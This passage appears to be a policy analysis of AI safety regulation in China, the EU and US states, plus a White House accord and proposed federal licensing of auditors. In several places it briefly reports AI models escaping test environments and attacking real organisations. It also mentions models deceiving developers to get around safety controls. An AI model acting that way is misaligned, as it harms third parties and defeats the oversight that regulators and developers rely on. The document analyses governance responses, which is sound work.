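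Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles. They don't think either is permanent, and they suggest learning from lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, before attempting full approval. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and regulators learned from disasters along the way. They acknowledge that learning from disasters is a flawed approach for AI, because the worst harms might be very hard to recover from.

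### Secret review or an "FDA for AI"

The history of drug deadlines supports the Cato Institute's view that the White House's informal reviews are less accountable than formal licensing. Carpenter could look for a pattern in the FDA's decisions because approval dates, warnings and withdrawals were public, and FDA staff could publicly dispute his data. Nobody could do the same for the White House's unpublished reviews. Secrecy prevents outsiders from estimating s and f, and so from finding out whether the reviews are worth having, though it doesn't necessarily make a reviewer less accurate.

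Cato is less convincing when it says that the FDA's established process "guarantees due process", because the same article says the FDA could impose extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. Written rules make such abuse easier to detect and challenge but don't make it impossible.

A formal system like the FDA's has the disadvantage of being slow. The White House cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks, while the FDA's standard review target is ten months, which begins only after years of trials. At the rate of progress that UK AISI estimated, a model held back for ten months would handle tasks less than a quarter as long as the newest models could. An "FDA for AI" that kept the FDA's timetable could easily do more harm than the secret reviews do, even if its decisions were fairer.

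Copying the FDA's stages might help more than copying its timetable. Mark and Scher like the way drug developers deal with regulators throughout development, because officials are then less likely to meet an unfamiliar risk after approval. AI developers and regulators could similarly agree on the tests before training ends and run some of them on early versions, so that the final review could be short. Mark and Scher also warn that American administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Early contact would not solve this if every update to a test required a long rulemaking.

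## Generative AI rules in China and the European Union

China has a published test for AI models with numerical pass marks, the kind of test many critics of the American reviews want. But it mostly covers illegal, offensive or politically unwelcome content and hardly touches catastrophic risk. The European Union (EU) regulates catastrophic risk directly, but it sets no pass marks for frontier models and does not make companies wait for approval.

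### Filing a chatbot in China

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public. Under Article 17, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Coverage depends on a service's influence on the public, so a very capable model with a small private audience may fall outside the rules.

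Companies file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice they wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so this is an approval regime rather than a notification requirement.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in 2024. The document sets the criteria for the Article 17 assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A company can assess its own service or hire an outside firm. The assessor decides whether the service meets each requirement and attaches evidence. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign the report.

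A company that misses a requirement can argue that another measure works equally well, or submit a plan for meeting it later. The report then concludes that the service has "partially met" the requirements. TC260-003 doesn't specify whether the regulator will accept such a report, or how long it may take to decide. A Chinese company can therefore prepare for its review much better than OpenAI could in June 2026, but it can't determine from the standard when it can launch.

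### What the Chinese test measures

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), succeeded TC260-003 and took effect on November 1, 2025. It keeps the main numerical requirements of the earlier document. The company writes its own banks of test questions, each of a minimum size, and then tests the model on a random sample.

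| What the company tests | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | All training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
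| Training data, checked by software | All training data | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of "socialist core values". Three of these are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming national security or the country's image, and encouraging separatism. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine more risks are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

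The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the eight "core values" risks, or 400 of the minimum 2,000. These risks also account for at least 160 of the 500 questions that a model should refuse. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics; the model has to discuss these subjects in a way the authorities accept.

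None of the 31 risks is specifically about hacking, biological weapons or loss of control. An assessor could treat instructions for a weapon as a danger to national security or to someone's health, but neither standard requires a question about such instructions. TC260-003 told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to watch for models that could help people write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard drops the chapter that contained the warning.

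A Chinese model that could take over UK AISI's simulated company network would therefore pass the assessment if its answers to ordinary users were acceptable. It might not need an assessment if its developer gave it only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because the rules cover services to the public.

### Whether precision is the problem

Adding biological weapons as a thirty-second risk would not fix the scoring. Risks outside the first two groups need only 20 questions each, so a model could give a dangerous answer to all 20 and lose just one percentage point on a bank of 2,000. Even a separate 90% pass mark, though tolerable for rude remarks, would be far too low for instructions that could kill thousands of people, because a user who got a refusal could ask again.

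Another weakness is that companies control the test questions. The 2025 standard suggests that they use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. Its rules for the main test bank call for monthly updates, but not for questions the model has never seen. A high score may therefore show mainly that the company trained the model on similar questions. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, also thought it unclear whether officials could enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

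But parts of the standard are worth copying, and its precision is not the problem. A limit on refusing harmless questions is especially useful, because without one a developer can make a model look safer by blocking nearly everything. When American officials let Claude Fable 5 return, they published no limit on how many harmless requests its new classifier could block. Separate marks for dangerous cyber requests and legitimate cyber work would have shown both the classifier's benefit and its drawback.

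China also wrote its test quickly. TC260 released a draft in October 2023 and the final document in February 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The committee's task was easier than writing a test for catastrophic risk, because Chinese officials already knew what content they wanted to forbid and an assessor can usually recognise it by reading an answer. Testing whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen requires deep knowledge of biology and of what novices get wrong, so a government in a hurry will probably write whichever test is easiest to score.

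Some Chinese specialists also want tests of the more dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, where the harms would be widespread and hard to reverse. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a group that included contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but the recommendation isn't Chinese government policy. The group also examined 24 countries and found most of them better at setting up institutions than at technical evaluation or verification.

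### European duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) computing operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also apply the label to models trained with less computation. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU covers more models than any American state law and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

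Since August 2025 the developer of such a model has had to evaluate it, including by attacking its safeguards, and to reduce the risks it finds. The Act does not require an outsider to do the evaluation. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these duties into more detailed commitments. The Code is voluntary and names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, a company that signs must write a safety framework that states what triggers an evaluation (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

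The company then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report covers the risks the company identified, its analysis of them and its safeguards, and is due before the model goes on the market. The AI Office can object, but the company can release the model without waiting for a reply, so the review has no deadline and doesn't need one. The deadlines in the Code apply to the company, which must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

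The Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, provided it justifies its choice. The Chinese test, by contrast, sets exact pass marks, but for less important dangers. The European approach suits an unsettled science because companies can change their tests without waiting for a new law. However, it also lets a company choose a lenient limit, which a small office must then show is unreasonable.

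Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### The Commission's powers

For the first year, the Commission could not punish a developer that ignored these duties, but it gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists these powers, including demanding documents, obtaining access to a model to test it, and ordering a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the limit would be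 €600 million.

Although the EU does not approve models before they go on the market, the Act also allows the Commission to have a dangerous model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. These powers would not help once a developer had published the model's weights. The law sets out when the Commission may act, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. Anthropic had much less legal protection of this kind when it received the American letter in June.

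The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. A Commission official told Soares that it has 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible, because developers' reports are of little use unless qualified staff have time to read them critically.

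Political pressure may also discourage the Commission from using its powers against American companies, even where those powers are clear. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

### The late standards for high-risk systems

A different part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or assesses loans. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas, such as accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight, in which the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for detailed technical standards for these systems. A company that follows an officially recognised standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities have to prove that it broke the law.

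The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in 2021, but by the autumn of 2025 the standards were badly late. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, describes heated arguments among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, participation and governance. Some wanted to move fast enough to meet the deadline, while others put more weight on technical quality and broad agreement.

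In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, the standards bodies would skip the final vote and leave remaining comments for the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Even with these shortcuts, the target was the last quarter of 2026, after the legal deadline.

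The Commission proposed a postponement the following month, as Euronews (2025) reported. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules were due to apply. Its two main reasons are the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The rules now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

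The first of the standards, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, controls and documents its work, and not how accurate or secure a system must be. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" is therefore somewhat overstated. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the standard gained legal effect on October 14, ten weeks after the original deadline.

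A company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the new date can generally keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Each postponement therefore lets more systems onto the market under the old rules and gives companies a reason not to redesign them.

### What a fixed date can achieve

Europe's experience is good evidence that a legal deadline isn't enough to produce a technical standard. But deadlines do have some effect. The standards bodies adopted their emergency measures because the deadline was approaching. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. In the United States, officials said they had finished their review framework by the August deadline, though they kept it secret.

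The documents were finished on time because their drafters avoided the hardest part of the work, setting the thresholds. The Code lets companies choose their own, and nobody outside the American process knows whether the framework contains any. The hundreds of experts who must agree on how to measure accuracy or security are slower, and many of them work for companies that would benefit from a delay.

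The Commission originally wanted the high-risk rules to start once the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies more certainty, but, as with the original dates, nothing ensures that the other standards will be ready in time. Tying the rules to the standards without a final date would be worse, because anyone who wanted to avoid the rules could delay them by obstructing the committee.

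A law could also provide a fallback. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver standards, but according to the 2026 regulation, these were late too. A fallback is useful only if somebody writes it before the deadline. It could be a short, deliberately crude test that a better standard can later replace.

None of this work will set a pass mark for frontier models. The delayed standards are for high-risk systems, and general-purpose models have only the Code. The European Commission says the AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years. UK AISI estimated that the length of task models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow more than thirtyfold in two years.

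### Europe's wait for Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the European Commission could not yet enforce its right to inspect such models, so it had to ask for access. In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said officials had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI was quicker to offer access to its new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

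Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that at the end of May, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask for access to the model. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the American export controls then got in the way. On July 1 the Commission confirmed that the offer had not led to any access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

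By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under a voluntary arrangement that had taken five months to reach, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission did not say whether its new powers had helped. Britain had no comparable law, yet UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic gave the model to its partners. Anthropic evidently wanted to work with UK AISI, and a skilled institute that developers trust may get access sooner than a regulator with stronger legal powers.

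The Commission might have struggled even if its powers had begun earlier. The Act covers models that a company places on the EU market. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general sale everywhere because it was dangerous, which may also have kept it outside the Act's rules for dangerous models. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* notes that the Act can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output. The law firm considers it unclear whether that would include a model that Europeans can't use but that someone abroad uses to hack European computers.

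## State disclosure laws and the White House Accord

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to write and publish their own safety standards and to report serious incidents. Developers face fines for lying about either. None of the laws requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. In September 2026 the White House and six companies signed a similar one-page agreement, which no law enforces.

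### What the three laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the act covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before have the most demanding duties.

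New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold. Only a handful of models exceeded it in mid-2026, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws apply to any such developer whose models are available in those states, so a company can't avoid them by moving to Texas.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
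|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with most duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
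| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten topics (Mayer Brown, 2025), including the thresholds for deciding that a model could cause a catastrophe, the measures to reduce that risk, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. Before deploying a new model, the developer must also publish a report with the results of its safety assessments.

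SB 53 also covers some activity before a model's release. A company's framework must address decisions to use a model extensively inside the company, and the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. These requirements could apply to models like the unreleased ones behind the cryptography findings.

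New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The original text allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The lower fines in the table come from Hochul's announcement, as cited in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

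New York has a stronger regulator than California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, so it may be able to demand more of developers without new legislation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the California Department of Technology can only recommend updates to definitions such as "frontier model", which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

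Illinois is the only one of the three states to require a yearly audit. CSIS reports that California lawmakers added an outside evaluator requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and that New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Developers in those two states must disclose whether they used outside assessors, but they don't have to use them. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company complies with its own safety framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). The public gets a redacted summary, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general get the full report.

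### What the laws leave to the developer

According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The state sets the trigger threshold, but each company chooses its own test method and pass mark. A company could apparently set a very lenient limit on how much its model may help a novice make a pathogen and still comply, as long as it describes that limit honestly.

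The laws mostly require what the leading companies were already doing. CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the state's House passed it unanimously, published a governance framework designed to match all three laws. Even so, the laws stop a company from quietly dropping its framework when a competitor gets ahead.

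The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The EU can fine a developer 3%. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit from the attorney general would be embarrassing, but the fine itself would hardly matter to a developer that stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars from an early release.

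Companies that write their own standards also have a reason to be vague. Outsiders can catch a developer breaking a promise to withhold any model capable of taking over a simulated company network, but not a promise to take "appropriate measures." Publication may encourage companies to be more specific, because researchers and journalists can compare the frameworks and embarrass the company with the weakest one. Officials could settle the matter by rejecting vague frameworks, if they decide the law lets them.

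The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In National Law Review's summary of SB 53, it includes a loss of control or a theft of weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. In July 2026, models under test attacked real organisations but injured nobody, so a developer could have argued that it didn't have to report the incidents. Officials might have replied that a model breaking out of its test environment had deceived its developer. The argument wasn't tested because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the incidents publicly.

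### The Carnegie study of SB 53

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should put SB 53 into practice. The study describes an evidence dilemma in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence for later rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims.

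The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Because SB 53 is intended to produce evidence about what a good standard would contain, it can't be blamed for lacking one, but it should be judged by the quality of that evidence.

Singer and colleagues think SB 53 is a critical first step. They identify several choices California faces as it begins to implement the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail probably matters most. If California accepts general statements of good intentions, officials and researchers will learn little from them, and an auditor will have little to check.

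They also want California to strengthen the field of outside evaluators, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI. A company could go through several rounds of this before releasing anything, so the quarterly summaries of internal risk could become the most important documents the state receives.

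The field is small, as the later jobs of the study's contributors show. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has joined OpenAI. A fourth contributor works at Transluce, a research group that now assesses OpenAI's models. Moves like these are normal where few people have the skills, and they mean that the people who write the rules, follow them and check them will often be former colleagues. They are no reason to distrust the study.

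### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute calls the same agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which describes it as a four-point plan.

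The companies committed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
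- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the Accord's point about hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that models had reached beyond their test environments. Like SB 53, the Accord covers models before their release.

The White House Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories said only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers, might treat a broken public promise as deception, but only if the promise was specific enough to show that the company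 had broken it.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), the Cato Institute calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. Cato had objected to the White House's informal power over releases, and under the Accord no official decides whether a model may go on sale. But the Accord did not replace the June review, so companies now have both voluntary commitments and an unpublished federal process.

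Earlier promises of this kind have a mixed record. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from many of the same companies. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and only some clearly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article also cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that found progress on testing and cybersecurity but less on publicly reporting what systems could do.

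Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord does not specify a testing method or a common auditor. Its auditors are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a filter blocks everything the company designed it to block, even if the design ignores an obvious danger.

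The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could produce a shared minimum, but competitors who agree on limits may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Companies that fear such suits may prefer vague best practices to a firm common limit, although a firm limit would do more for safety.

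### Dates before standards

On December 3, members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies and set dates. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. The companies also committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by January 31, 2027. According to CNA (2026), they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

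The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. An experienced auditor could help a company write better standards, but this creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who helped draft a standard will be reluctant to report later that it was too weak. The White House's announcement also leaves open whether one minimum will apply to all six companies, and it contains no pass mark.

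The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of October 4, which is around February 1, the day after the companies' standards are due. Its four leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of them runs the government's AI testing centre. If the task force finds a danger the companies overlooked, its report will come too late to shape the first version of their standards.

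A fixed date can still be useful. In September the companies promised to hire auditors but gave no date. The public can now check on January 1 whether they have hired any, though it will be much harder to tell whether the auditors are any good.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the companies had already given outsiders access. The nonprofit research group METR had helped to assess OpenAI's escaped models. Anthropic later announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

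OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask a group to delay publication.

These evaluators could learn far more than an auditor who visits once a year. They may see a problem while a model is still in training, when the developer can fix it easily. The Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so a company might argue that it has already met that commitment.

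Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank. METR can publish a critical report, but its influence then depends on whether customers, journalists or officials react. METR also has some reason to be tactful if it hopes to keep its access.

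Redactions are reasonable when a report would reveal how to get past a safeguard. But the most alarming findings are often the most confidential, and a reader can't tell whether a company removed a passage because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. A report published two months after a model's release comes too late to inform the decision to release it. An agreed scope can also leave risks untested, since a group hired to look for sabotage may never test for help with biological weapons. The companies could at least publish each group's scope and how many redactions and delays they requested.

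### Marking a company against its own rules

"We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, after Newsom signed two bills on private auditors. An auditor assesses the company independently, but the company still decides what is assessed and, under the Illinois law and the Accord, what counts as adequate. A strict developer can therefore fail on a detail while a careless one passes.

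Defenders reply that nobody outside the companies yet knows how to write better rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Experience elsewhere supports this. Europe's technical standards came late even for simpler systems, and China's test is precise but mostly measures the wrong dangers. Developers also have the unreleased models, private test results and many of the people who understand them.

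The reply is a good argument against a detailed government standard for every danger, but it doesn't justify having no minimum standard. Some useful rules need no scientific breakthrough. A state could require someone to check that the test environment is isolated before each dangerous test, which might have caught Anthropic's configuration error. The state could also require a numerical limit wherever a reliable test exists, as for simulated network attacks, and leave companies more freedom on biology, where the tests are poorer.

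The reply that only developers know enough to set standards also gets weaker with time. If SB 53 works as intended, officials will have several years of frameworks, test results and incident reports to compare, and they could make the better companies' practices the minimum for the rest. Anyone still giving that reply then would be conceding that disclosure had taught the government very little.

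Newsom moved in this direction on November 18, less than a year after SB 53 took effect. Experts he had convened recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and that independent testers check models throughout training and deployment. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would also gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement.

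Opinion on shutdown powers has shifted quickly. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, also included a shutdown provision, and a CSIS analysis covering the period to June 2026 found that the idea had lost support. Later incidents made it easier to defend. An emergency power also depends less on a finished standard, since officials can recognise that a model is attacking hospitals without first agreeing on a pass mark. The power would still need limits, or California could issue an unexplained order like the federal government's against Anthropic.

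A federal standard could spare the states some of this work. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let developers meet certain duties by following substantially equivalent federal requirements. The Accord imposes no requirements, and the June framework is voluntary and unpublished, so neither seems a plausible substitute.

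## Proposals for a body to set and update safety standards

By late 2026 many people agreed that frontier models should have a safety standard, but they disagreed about who should write it. Dean Ball wants private auditors licensed by the government. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants an industry body under federal supervision, and the think tank Third Way wants a compulsory review before release. Two members of Congress have introduced a bill, and Anthropic has drafted another.

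The faults of the 2026 reviews and the record of older systems suggest seven requirements for a workable one:

- staff who understand frontier models well enough to judge them
- a public trigger, so that a developer knows in advance whether the review applies
- a test method that developers can read, even if the questions stay secret
- a pass mark
- a review deadline, with a default outcome if the reviewer misses it
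- written reasons, and an appeal to somebody else
- fixed dates for revising the standard

None of the proposals meets all seven, and most are weakest on the pass mark.

### Ball's licensed verifiers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to let developers choose oversight by a private body, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue participating developers in tort when customers misused their models. The government would authorise several such bodies, which would compete on cost, methods and technical standards.

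By June 2026 Ball was open to making certification compulsory for the largest laboratories. In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter, he also suggests that the government could buy only from certified companies. Even without a legal requirement, he expects large corporations to avoid uncertified laboratories and insurers to be wary of them.

Ball prefers private auditors to government staff mainly because of skill and speed. Qualified people expect salaries far above government scales and large amounts of computing power at short notice, which the law often stops an agency from providing. Auditors may also have to invent new methods, such as continuous audits carried out partly by AI. Ball hopes that foreign governments would trust a private body more than a federal agency, which could spare American companies some duplicate checks in Europe. That seems optimistic if the US government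 licenses the body.

Separate bodies could specialise in cyber risks, biological risks and laboratories' use of AI to build better AI. At first, each developer would write its own standard in its safety framework. Ball thinks the auditors might agree on best practices after a few years, and that they or a government agency could then write a common standard. Nobody in his scheme reviews individual releases, so there is no review deadline. The penalty for a bad laboratory is losing its certificate.

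### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It adopted much of Ball's idea under the name "independent verification organisations". According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), CAISI's director would have licensed and overseen them. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's three-year clause restricting state laws. The draft also included a budget for CAISI of at least $100 million a year.

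After seven weeks of comments, the two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Capitol Releases describes it as an updated version of the draft's Commerce Department provisions. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would take over the licensing.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger companies. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it by its release and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and has revenue above $50 million must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. If its spending exceeds $10 billion and its revenue exceeds $5 billion, it must also hire a licensed verifier.

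The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The verifier's review goes further than the state laws and the White House Accord, under which a company can pass by keeping weak promises. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks and would have to review those requirements at least once a year. Each verifier would propose its own tests in its licence application and could lose the licence if technology made those tests obsolete.

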